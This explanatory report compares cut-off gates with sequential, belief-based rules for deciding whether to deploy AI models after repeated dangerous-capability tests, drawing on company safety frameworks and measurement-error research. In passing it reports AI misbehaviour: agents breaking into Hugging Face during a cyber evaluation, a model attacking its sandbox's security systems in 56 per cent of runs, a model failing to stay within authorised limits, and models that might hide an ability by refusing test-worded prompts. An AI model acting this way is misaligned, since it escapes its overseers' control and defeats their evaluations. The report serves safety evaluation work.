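# Cut-off scores and sequential decision rules for deploying AI models after repeated evaluations

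## What is being decided, and what are the two kinds of rule?

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members build such models, describes the practice. Evaluators check, for instance, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or could carry out a cyberattack on its own. The results go to people who can make a go or no-go decision. They usually see more than one result. Developers may test snapshots of a model during training, watch its benchmark scores for early signs of a jump in ability, and begin longer assessments when a result comes near a level of concern. If a result is bad, they may change the model and test it again.

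The decision-maker therefore has a record of several scores, often with changes to the model in between. They can decide by comparing the latest score with a fixed limit, or by using all the scores in the record.

Any such rule has to work from indirect evidence. Evaluators cannot observe a model's latent capability, which is what it can actually do in the domain tested, so they infer it from scores. A score is the observed result of one evaluation run, such as the share of tasks solved. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a formal model on this distinction in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. In their model, each AI system has a true level of danger on a single scale, different tests probe different levels, and the estimate is the highest level that any test detects. A test never detects a level above the true one, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.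 Ordinary benchmark scores can err in both directions, because a weak model can also guess well or be graded leniently.

The capability may also change. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, treat AI risk as a hidden state that changes over a system's life, and they criticise methods that check only whether a threshold has been crossed. Their framework is for monitoring systems already in use, not for deciding on release, but the problem is at least as great before release, when the developer is deliberately changing the model between tests.

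### The five actions

After each score, the developer can do one of five things. It can deploy the model. It can deploy it with restrictions, such as access for trusted partners only, low usage limits, or hosted access that it can later withdraw. It can hold the model, keeping it back unchanged. It can mitigate, which means making a change meant to lower the risk, such as further training, unlearning (training that aims to remove a particular ability) or adding a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. Or it can test again.

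Published guidance contains much the same options. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe a cycle in which developers reassess the risk after each mitigation and, if it is still unacceptable, mitigate further, halt deployment or recall the model. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists slightly different options: deploy or block, raise or lower the system's autonomy, escalate to human review, or roll back a change. Recall applies only to models already released, so it is not part of the choice considered here.

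The actions differ in how they affect the evidence. Another test adds a score without changing the model. A mitigation may change the model, in which case the old scores describe the earlier version. Holding changes neither the model nor the scores, but the developer loses the use of a model that may have been fine.

Retesting costs time and money, and its value depends on how costly a mistake would be. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) measured this trade-off outside the field of dangerous capabilities. Its method is to decide immediately when the benchmark evidence is sufficient and to take another measurement when it is not. On JARVIS, a materials dataset, this was the cheaper policy as long as one extra measurement cost less than 20.7 per cent of the cost of a false deployment decision. On Tox21, a toxicity dataset, the break-even point was only 1.18 per cent. These results are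 too far apart to give a general figure for the value of a retest.

### Threshold gates and sequential rules

A threshold gate compares the latest score with a fixed cut-off, the score at which the decision changes, and ignores earlier scores. The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks are related but broader, since many describe an ability in words without specifying what score would indicate it.

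A gate can have more than two outcomes. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a framework for companies that adopt generative AI, proposes two thresholds for each measure. A system that reaches the stricter threshold may scale up without additional controls, and the looser threshold is the minimum. If a system scores between the two, the company deploys it with closer review or a narrower scope and commits to a date for reaching the stricter threshold. If the confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) spans both thresholds, the company collects more samples before deciding. This is still a threshold gate if each decision uses only the latest measurement, but not if the company pools the new samples with the old ones, because it is then using the record.

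A sequential rule bases its decision on the record of tests and actions so far. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) formalizes this for a smaller decision, whether to release one output of an AI system or keep searching for a better one. That decision must be a function of the history, which at step *t* contains the task and every candidate and score up to that point. For the release of a model, the history consists of the scores *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₜ and the actions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₜ₋₁ taken between them. A gate is a function of *s*ₜ only, while a sequential rule is a function of the whole history.

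Industrial quality control has long had a similar pair of rules. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, covers plans for accepting or rejecting a batch of goods, called a lot. Under a single sampling plan, the inspector draws one sample, counts the defective items and decides. Multiple and sequential plans also let the inspector draw another sample and decide again. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans*, a single plan needs only two numbers, which are how many items to inspect and the largest number of defects at which the lot still passes. The parallel with AI is imperfect because a lot stays the same between samples, whereas an AI developer often retrains the model between evaluations.

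Many sequential rules don't involve probabilities. For example, "deploy after two passes in a row" is sequential because the decision depends on the previous score as well as the latest. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate rule for AI agents that propose changes to themselves and test each change on the same fixed set of tasks. The evidence needed to accept a change rises with the number of rounds and the number of changes already accepted, so a test result that is good enough in round 1 can be too weak in round 50. This keeps the chance of one or more mistaken acceptances over the entire run below a limit that the user chooses beforehand.

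A belief-based rule is a sequential rule that chooses each action using only the developer's current belief, meaning the probability the developer assigns to each possible state of the model given the whole record. Two records that lead to the same belief must therefore lead to the same action. A rule that requires two passes in a row does not meet this condition, as the example below will show. When the model's state can change between tests, decision theorists describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a framework for repeated choice in which the decision-maker observes the true state only through noisy signals.

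A developer can fix either kind of rule before testing starts. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends settling capability thresholds while the evaluation is being designed, on the grounds that a dispute during the final assessment does far more harm than one during design. To follow that advice with a sequential rule, the developer also has to write down how each earlier score will count and what happens after a mitigation.

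### Odds, evidence and the two errors

Updating a belief takes three quantities. The simplest case has two possible states, "dangerous" and "acceptable". The prior is the probability of each state before the test. It is convenient to express it as odds, the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is acceptable, so that an even prior has odds of 1. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed result is if the model is dangerous than if it is acceptable. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior odds, meaning the odds after the test:

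posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises the odds of danger, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The posterior odds after one test become the prior odds for the next. If the errors of the two tests are independent and the model has not changed, the developer multiplies the ratios together.

The same evaluation result can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often dangerous and acceptable models do harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that produces no harmful output on a benchmark of 520 prompts. If a dangerous model does harm on 1 per cent of prompts and an acceptable one on half a per cent, the likelihood ratio of this clean result, dangerous to acceptable, is about 0.07. That lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 50 to about 7 per cent. If both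 rates are ten times smaller, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent. These rates are Kaur's assumptions, not measurements of any model, but whatever the true rates are, a clean result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced one too.

To act on a belief about a model, the developer must also decide how bad each possible mistake would be. A false pass means deploying a model that is too dangerous, and a false block means holding back one that is acceptable. (Quality engineers call the risks of these mistakes the consumer's risk and the producer's risk.) Kaur writes *L* for the loss from a false pass divided by the loss from a false block. If the only choice is between deploying and holding, the developer minimises expected loss by deploying when the posterior odds that the model is too dangerous are 1/*L* or less.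 The worse a false pass is relative to a delay, the stronger the evidence of safety must be. Most people in the field would put *L* well above 1 for catastrophic risks, though how far above is a judgement about harm that cannot be made from evaluation scores.

### The running example

In an invented example, an evaluation suite has 100 independent tasks, and success on each task is evidence that the model is dangerous. An acceptable model solves each task with probability 0.10 and a dangerous model with probability 0.20. The two types are equally likely before testing. Under the threshold gate, a model is deployed if it solves 14 tasks or fewer. A false pass (deploying a dangerous model) has a loss of 10, and a false block (blocking an acceptable one) has a loss of 1.

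The cut-off is 14 because that is the highest score that an acceptable model produces more often than a dangerous one does. The costs make *L* equal to 10, so a belief-based rule with only two options, deploy or hold, will deploy when the odds of danger are 1 to 10 or lower, a probability of at most 1 in 11 (about 9 per cent).

Each solved task multiplies the odds of danger by 0.20/0.10 = 2, and each failed task multiplies them by 0.80/0.90 = 8/9. After *k* successes in *n* tasks, starting from even odds,

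posterior odds = 2ᵏ × (8/9)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With a single run, these odds always rise with the score, so a belief-based rule amounts to a cut-off on that score. A gate with its cut-off in the right place will make the same decisions. Their decisions can differ only when there is more evidence than one score, or when the prior varies between models.

The table below gives five possible records of two runs, assuming that the developer did not change the model between runs and that the runs' errors are independent.

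| First score, latest score | Threshold gate | Two passes in a row | Successes in 200 tasks | Probability of danger | Belief-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 14 | deploy | deploy | 22 | 0.3% | deploy |
| 15, 7 | deploy | hold | 22 | 0.3% | deploy |
| 7, 15 | hold | hold | 22 | 0.3% | deploy |
| 14, 14 | deploy | deploy | 28 | 30% | hold |
| 20, 14 | deploy | hold | 34 | 98% | hold |

The first three records contain the same number of successes, so they produce the same belief. But the gate holds back the third model because its one poor result came last, and the rule of two passes rejects two of the three. In the last row, the gate deploys a model that is almost certainly dangerous. These records were hand-picked, so they don't measure how often each rule goes wrong.

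The table also depends heavily on the assumption that the model did not change between runs. Suppose that the developer retrained the last model after it scored 20. If the retraining removed the dangerous ability, the 20 describes a model that no longer exists, and the 14 is the only evidence about the current one. If the model merely learned to refuse questions worded like those in the suite, it still has the ability, so the 20 still counts and the 14 is misleading. It also matters whether the runs are independent. If both contain the same flaw, such as a faulty grader, the second run repeats the first one's mistake, and multiplying the likelihood ratios overstates what the developer knows. The choice between the two kinds of rule therefore depends on when the record of past scores contains information that the latest score lacks. That is determined by how noisy each score is, how much error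 the runs share, and how much the model has changed since the earlier runs.

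## How do AI developers use capability cut-offs today?

The cut-off in the running example is 14 solved tasks out of 100, but three leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, define their thresholds in words. Each company has a safety framework, a document that sets out dangerous levels of ability and the precautions the company plans to take when a model reaches them. Staff choose the tests and decide what the scores mean. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 such frameworks. All 12 cover accountability, nine cover how often to evaluate, and eight set conditions for halting development.

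Anthropic's rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, and Google DeepMind's are in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, whose thresholds Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) reproduce word for word in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. OpenAI has since added to those rules in a series of posts, most recently *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026).

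### What the frameworks require

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a threshold | Four described abilities: helping to make known chemical or biological weapons, helping to make novel ones, sabotage by AI with unintended goals, and automated research | Described abilities in each risk area, at two levels, High and Critical | Described abilities that could lead to severe harm (Critical Capability Levels), plus lower "tracked" levels in some areas |
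| When the company reassesses | Every 3 to 6 months, and when it releases a significantly more capable model | Before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release | Before the first release of a new frontier model, and for later versions if their capability has risen enough |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not fully specified; an advisory group may review decisions and a board committee may oversee them | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
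| How mitigations count | Staff assess the risk that remains and weigh it against the benefits | Staff judge whether all the protections together are sufficient | Staff assess the risk that remains, with a safety case at the Critical level |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in any detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its threshold for automated research is the closest to a numerical cut-off. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. To judge the second condition, staff must still estimate how fast AI would have progressed without automation.

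Google DeepMind uses something closer to a cut-off on scores. It sets "alert thresholds" below its Critical Capability Levels to get warning before a model reaches those levels. These thresholds can draw on expert opinion as well as evaluation results. When a model reaches one, the company analyses the risk and draws up a response. If it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may respond by moving the alert threshold. The company can therefore change the cut-off after seeing the result, which a threshold gate does not allow.

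Google DeepMind's rule for later versions of a model is the clearest example of earlier results affecting a decision. After further training, staff compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment. They repeat the assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable; otherwise, they rely on the earlier assessment. Anthropic makes a similar comparison to decide whether a new model needs its own analysis between regular reports, which must also review past decisions.

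The companies are less clear about who weighs this evidence. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's section on governance "thin" and criticises its reliance on internal judgement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July, which OpenAI denies. Anthropic names its two decision-makers. It also requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when a decision rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

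### How Anthropic moved from fixed tests to argument

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified evaluations in advance, required them every three months, and called for a wide margin between current models' capabilities and the dangerous level. In October 2024, the company replaced the specified evaluations with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold itself, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also extended the interval between evaluations to six months, because the shorter one had led staff to test often at the expense of testing well.

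As models improved, it became harder to show that they had not crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported in its public log of changes to the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The report was in effect a precaution, because Anthropic was less sure of its conclusion.

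Version 3.0 followed two weeks later and changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 separates the precautions Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally. Anthropic commits to delay only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and either Anthropic has a clear lead or it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. In the second case, it must match those competitors' precautions.

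The new version also dropped the fixed lists of safeguards for future levels of ability. Anthropic must now assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. This resembles comparing losses under a belief-based rule, but Anthropic does not have to quantify the risk or the benefits.

Commentators disagree about the change. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, though whether the change does good will depend on how Anthropic and its competitors behave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

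Anthropic has also changed the wording of a threshold after testing models against it. In April 2026, its threshold for novel weapons referred to "significantly" helping expert-backed teams. As Anterola and colleagues report, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already met this wording if read literally, but that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. In May, it revised the threshold to require that a model be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but nobody can calculate a cut-off's error rate in advance if the company may redefine it once models reach it.

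### GPT-6 Astra: a sequence of evidence and actions

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the most fully documented recent case of a developer acting repeatedly as evidence came in. The evidence concerned the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

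OpenAI first acted before it had decided whether Astra met this definition. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, extended its monitoring of the model, and planned further tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

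A belief-based rule can work in the same way. The developer in the running example holds a model back if it puts the probability of danger above about 9 per cent, even if it thinks danger is unlikely. OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" might express a similar attitude, but OpenAI did not publish a probability or say how low one would have to be for work to continue as normal.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI attributed these measures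 to both the break-in and the early results on Astra, so they cannot be read as a response to Astra's scores alone. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company assigned its model Astra the Critical level on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. Running the same test again would not have resolved this, because contamination is an error shared by every run. OpenAI instead built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used software component that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT‑5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In separate work led by experts, Astra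 broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI concluded from the combined evidence that Astra met the definition. OpenAI's examples are impressive, but they cover only a few systems, and the definition requires "many". OpenAI had to judge how many systems were enough and how far success on one predicts success on others.

After assigning the capability level, OpenAI decided separately whether its safeguards made release acceptable. It had run the capability tests with the access it gives to approved cyber defenders, so the safeguards in the ordinary product did not lower the level. On a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, GPT‑5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 per cent, leaving about one in twelve for other layers of protection to catch. In another test, OpenAI gave models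 very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT‑5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient but did not say what result would have been insufficient.

As a result, OpenAI deployed the model with restrictions. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber features first, followed by approved defenders, while other users would get a version with more safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, which is a smaller version of a false block. The rollout began on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

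On 28 September Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back models "like GPT‑6.1 Astra" when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The reported problem was the model's behaviour, which is not part of the definition of Critical cyber capability. A higher cyber score also cannot explain why OpenAI held this model back, since it had placed the first Astra at the top level and still released it.

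Since August, OpenAI has also started writing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These changes make the reasoning more formal, but the post does not give a rule for combining results from successive stages.

### The responses to GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 to show what difference a written threshold makes. Each had attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network ten times. OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 completed it twice, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it six times in the later of two published evaluations. OpenAI classified GPT‑5.5 as High in cyber capability and applied extra safeguards, including a trusted-access programme. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so its model's better results did not trigger any procedure under its policy. According to the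 paper, OpenAI had a working commitment, with a trigger set in advance and a result that clearly crossed it.

Anthropic's own documents support half of this comparison. Version 3.4 of its policy still has no threshold for cyberattack, so no written rule applied to Mythos Preview. But five days before the model's release, Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to take measures such as pausing development even when the policy did not require them. The case therefore leaves open what Anthropic did on its own initiative.

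The description of OpenAI is harder to reconcile with the company's account. OpenAI says it first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February, two months before GPT‑5.5. In another post, it said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach that level. The precautions were therefore not simply a reaction to GPT‑5.5's scores. The definition of High also contains no completion rate. It refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" to cyber operations, so someone has to decide whether a model that succeeds in two of ten attempts does that.

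Anterola and colleagues propose replacing such judgements with a binding cut-off. Any company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's completion rate on this simulated attack was distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule, they apply it to the lower end of a confidence interval, calculated by the Clopper–Pearson method. But that lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once (about 0.25 per cent for one success in ten attempts), so a single lucky run would still trigger the rule. A minimum rate above zero would fix the problem, but they prefer zero because any other figure would be harder to defend.

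### What the law requires

Governments have so far left most of these choices to the companies. In the voluntary Seoul commitments of 2024, developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act go further and require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. These are risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

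That definition describes a harm and does not translate into a test score. The authors add that SB 53 penalizes a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for missing a standard shared by all companies. They find no existing law or agreement that enforces such a standard, though they think the EU AI Act's code of practice or a successor to SB 53 could lead to one. In California, a company's legal justification for a deployment therefore depends heavily on what it wrote in its framework. If it wrote that its staff would judge the evidence as a whole, a regulator can check that they did so, but has no agreed score to compare their conclusion with.

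### Gate or judgement?

Suppose one of these companies had the last model in the running example, which scored 20, was retrained and then scored 14. The frameworks do not determine whether the company should deploy it. Google DeepMind's rule for later versions is based on increases in capability, so the fall to 14 would not in itself require a new assessment. Anthropic's staff would have to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable, and could use both scores as evidence. OpenAI's staff would have to decide whether the protections were sufficient. None of the three companies' published rules specify how much the earlier score of 20 should still count.

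Staff at these companies combine scores, expert opinion and comparisons with earlier models to decide whether a model has reached a level, and certain duties follow from that finding. None of the companies therefore uses a threshold gate in the strict sense, because the duties depend on a judgement rather than directly on a score. The link between finding and consequence is clearest at Google DeepMind, where a model that reaches no level counts as acceptable to deploy. At Anthropic, the consequences have followed less automatically since February 2026, because the company now also weighs benefits and its competitors' behaviour.

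Developers reach a verdict by judging the accumulated evidence. Much of that evidence is public, but the companies don't publish how much weight they give each piece. OpenAI published test results for Astra without saying how far each one changed its view, or which result would have led it to decide differently. Judgement has advantages over a formula. OpenAI's staff suspected that a perfect score was contaminated and built another test, which a rule that simply added up scores would not have prompted. But without the weights, outsiders cannot work out how often such judgements would produce a false pass or a false block, which they can do for a cut-off of 14.

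## How much of an evaluation score is measurement error?

To work out how often a cut-off of 14 would produce a false pass or a false block, one has to know how far a single score can stray from the model's average. Chance accounts for some of that distance. If a model solves each of *n* independent tasks with probability *p*, the standard error of its score, meaning the typical distance between the score and *p*, is

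standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

In the running example, the standard error is 3 points for an acceptable model and 4 for a dangerous one. About 95 per cent of scores fall within two standard errors of the average, so an acceptable model will usually score between 4 and 16 and a dangerous one between 12 and 28. The cut-off lies where these ranges overlap.

A developer doesn't know *p*, so it uses the observed score in the formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the resulting standard error beside every score. This substitution can be badly misleading on short tests. A model that solves none of 100 tasks gets a standard error of zero, which would mean the test had proved it incapable, but an exact binomial interval for its success rate extends to 3.6 per cent. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the usual error bars tend to be far too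 small on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, which would include the suite in the example.

The formula also assumes that tasks are unrelated, that the grader is right and that test conditions don't matter. Real evaluations often break all three assumptions.

### Tasks and runs

The binomial error mixes two kinds of luck: which tasks the evaluators happened to pick, and how the model happened to answer on the day. Miller separates them. If *x* is the model's average result on a given task and σ² is the variance of its results around that average, then

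variance of the score = (variance of *x* across tasks + average σ²) / *n*

Suppose the dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each task. Its 4-point standard error then comes entirely from random variation between runs, and averaging enough runs would remove it. Suppose instead that the model always solves a fifth of the tasks in the wider pool the suite was drawn from, and never solves the rest. Its standard error is still 4 points, but a second run on the same suite would give exactly the same score, so only new tasks would reduce the error.

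Real models fall between these extremes. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 many times on two sets of questions for AI assistants, with and without a search tool. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions rather than between attempts at the same question. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 on one set, FRAMES, and from 0.30 to 0.77 on the other, GAIA. That share would remain even after unlimited repeats, so repetition can remove at most 70 per cent of a single run's variance when the correlation is 0.30, and at most 23 per cent when it is 0.77. Estimating the correlation takes 8 to 16 trials on structured tasks and may take more than 32 on complex reasoning.

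Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, two attempts per task cut the variance by a third, six cut it by five ninths, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, as a shortcut. In a similar true-or-false example, the model always passes or always fails each task at temperature zero, which triples the part of the variance that repetition cannot remove.

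Scores can depend on the choice of tasks even within a narrow type. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that configure computer networks, generates many instances of each task from a template. Differences between instances accounted for 33 to 86 per cent of the variance in scores, depending on the model, while differences between the broad categories of task accounted for less than 8 per cent. Some of the variation between instances may be due to chance differences between runs. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that evaluators cannot distinguish a lucky answer from a real peculiarity of the task unless the model attempts it more than once.

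Tasks may also come in groups, such as five questions about one laboratory procedure. A model that understands the procedure will tend to answer all five correctly, so they carry less information than five unrelated questions. If every group contains *k* tasks and the results of any two tasks in a group have correlation *r*, the variance becomes

variance of the score = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

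With 20 groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the dangerous model's standard error rises from 4 points to 6.9. With perfect correlation it reaches 8.9, as though the suite had only 20 tasks. Miller gives a general correction for groups of unequal size, based on how far each pair of results in a group deviates from the average in the same direction. On DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error by only 10 per cent.

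### Failures that show up under repetition

For some safety questions, variation between runs is what matters. A user can resend a dangerous request after a refusal, so a developer needs to know how often the model complies.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) proposes Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, which adapts a method for testing electronic parts. Engineers raise the heat or voltage so that hidden faults appear sooner. Broadwater sends a model the same prompt many times and raises the sampling temperature. In a calibration run with 100 samples for each prompt and setting, the model failed 5.5 per cent of the time at temperature zero, 6.8 per cent at 0.7 and 7.6 per cent at 1.0. If a prompt has a 5.5 per cent failure rate, three samples will show no failures 84 per cent of the time.

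Broadwater's main experiment compared four models on the same prompts, using a shallow test and a deep one. The shallow test took three samples per prompt at temperature zero, as a benchmark might. The deep test took 100 samples at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Broadwater reports that models with similar results on the shallow test could have substantially different failure rates on the deep one.

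*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) counts any response that the grader did not label safe and coherent as a failure, so its failure rates include gibberish as well as harmful advice. The calibration model, Gemma 3N E4B, is small, and its rates are a poor guide to those of frontier systems. Broadwater warns that repeated responses may be correlated, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small. A shallow test, such as three samples on each of many prompts, can estimate the average failure rate without bias, but it is much worse at finding the particular prompts that fail one time in twenty.

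A model's consistency is harder to judge from short tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten models through 23,392 episodes and found that success on one attempt and success across repeated attempts diverged as tasks grew longer.

### Prompts, tools and graders

Some errors, such as those caused by the wording of the prompt, affect every run in the same way. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reproduces four benchmarks and reports that changes in prompt design moved accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, up on some types of task and down on others. In the running example, the average scores of an acceptable and a dangerous model are only 10 points apart.

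Access to tools can matter even more. In the same work, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74 per cent with tools and 38 per cent without them on MatSciBench, a materials science benchmark. If a developer tests a model without tools that its users will have, the score may be far too low, and repeating the test will not correct the error.

The test environment can also influence a model by accident. Microsoft (2026) describes an evaluation of whether agents would choose its Azure cloud service when the prompt didn't specify a provider. The test ran under the user name "azureuser". User names appear in file paths and error messages, so every run could contain the same hint.

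Graders make shared errors too. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the model credited 10.4 per cent of the missing points but rejected only 0.1 per cent of those present. Just five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors.

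A grader with these error rates would raise the average score of an acceptable model in the running example from 10 to about 19, nearly the average for a dangerous model under accurate grading. The gate would then block most acceptable models, however often the developer ran the suite. A grader that was too strict would cause false passes instead. Zhu's rates come from one model and one kind of task, but a developer can measure its own grader's error rates in the same way if it has some answers with known marks.

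### True scores and reliability

Psychologists met these problems in exams for people, and classical test theory was their first general treatment. It begins with one equation:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the same procedure. The error averages zero and has no correlation with the true score, so the variances of the two add up to the variance of the observed scores. Reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

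reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

The standard error of measurement converts this share back into points:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of observed scores × √(1 − reliability)

In the running example, half the models have a true score of 10 and half have a true score of 20, so the variance of true scores is 25. The error variance is 9 for acceptable models and 16 for dangerous ones, or 12.5 on average. Reliability is therefore 25/37.5, about 0.67, and the standard error of measurement is about 3.5 points. Doubling the suite to 200 independent tasks would raise reliability to 0.80.

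For a deployment decision, the standard error is usually more useful than reliability, because reliability also depends on which models the developer tests. If every model were acceptable, they would all have the same true score and the reliability of this suite would be zero, even though its scores would be no noisier. Zhu found the same effect in graded answers. A standard reliability coefficient (KR-20) was 0.522 on the AI grader's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct verdicts, so it did not reveal the grader's mistakes. In simulations with the same overall error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

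The standard error of measurement is also limited because it is an average over models. In the example, the error is 3 points for one type and 4 for the other. Item response theory, which models each task separately, can calculate precision at each level of ability.

A more serious problem is that the true score is the average under one particular procedure, including its prompt, tools and grader, rather than the latent capability. If the grader is lenient, the average over endless repetitions will converge on a score that is too high, and under classical test theory the excess is part of the true score. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter compares this to a thermometer that is perfectly reliable but always reads two degrees too high.

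### Why repetition has a floor

To see how much repetition can achieve, divide the error into a shared part, which is the same in every run, and an independent part, which changes from run to run. After *m* runs,

variance of the mean = shared variance + independent variance / *m*

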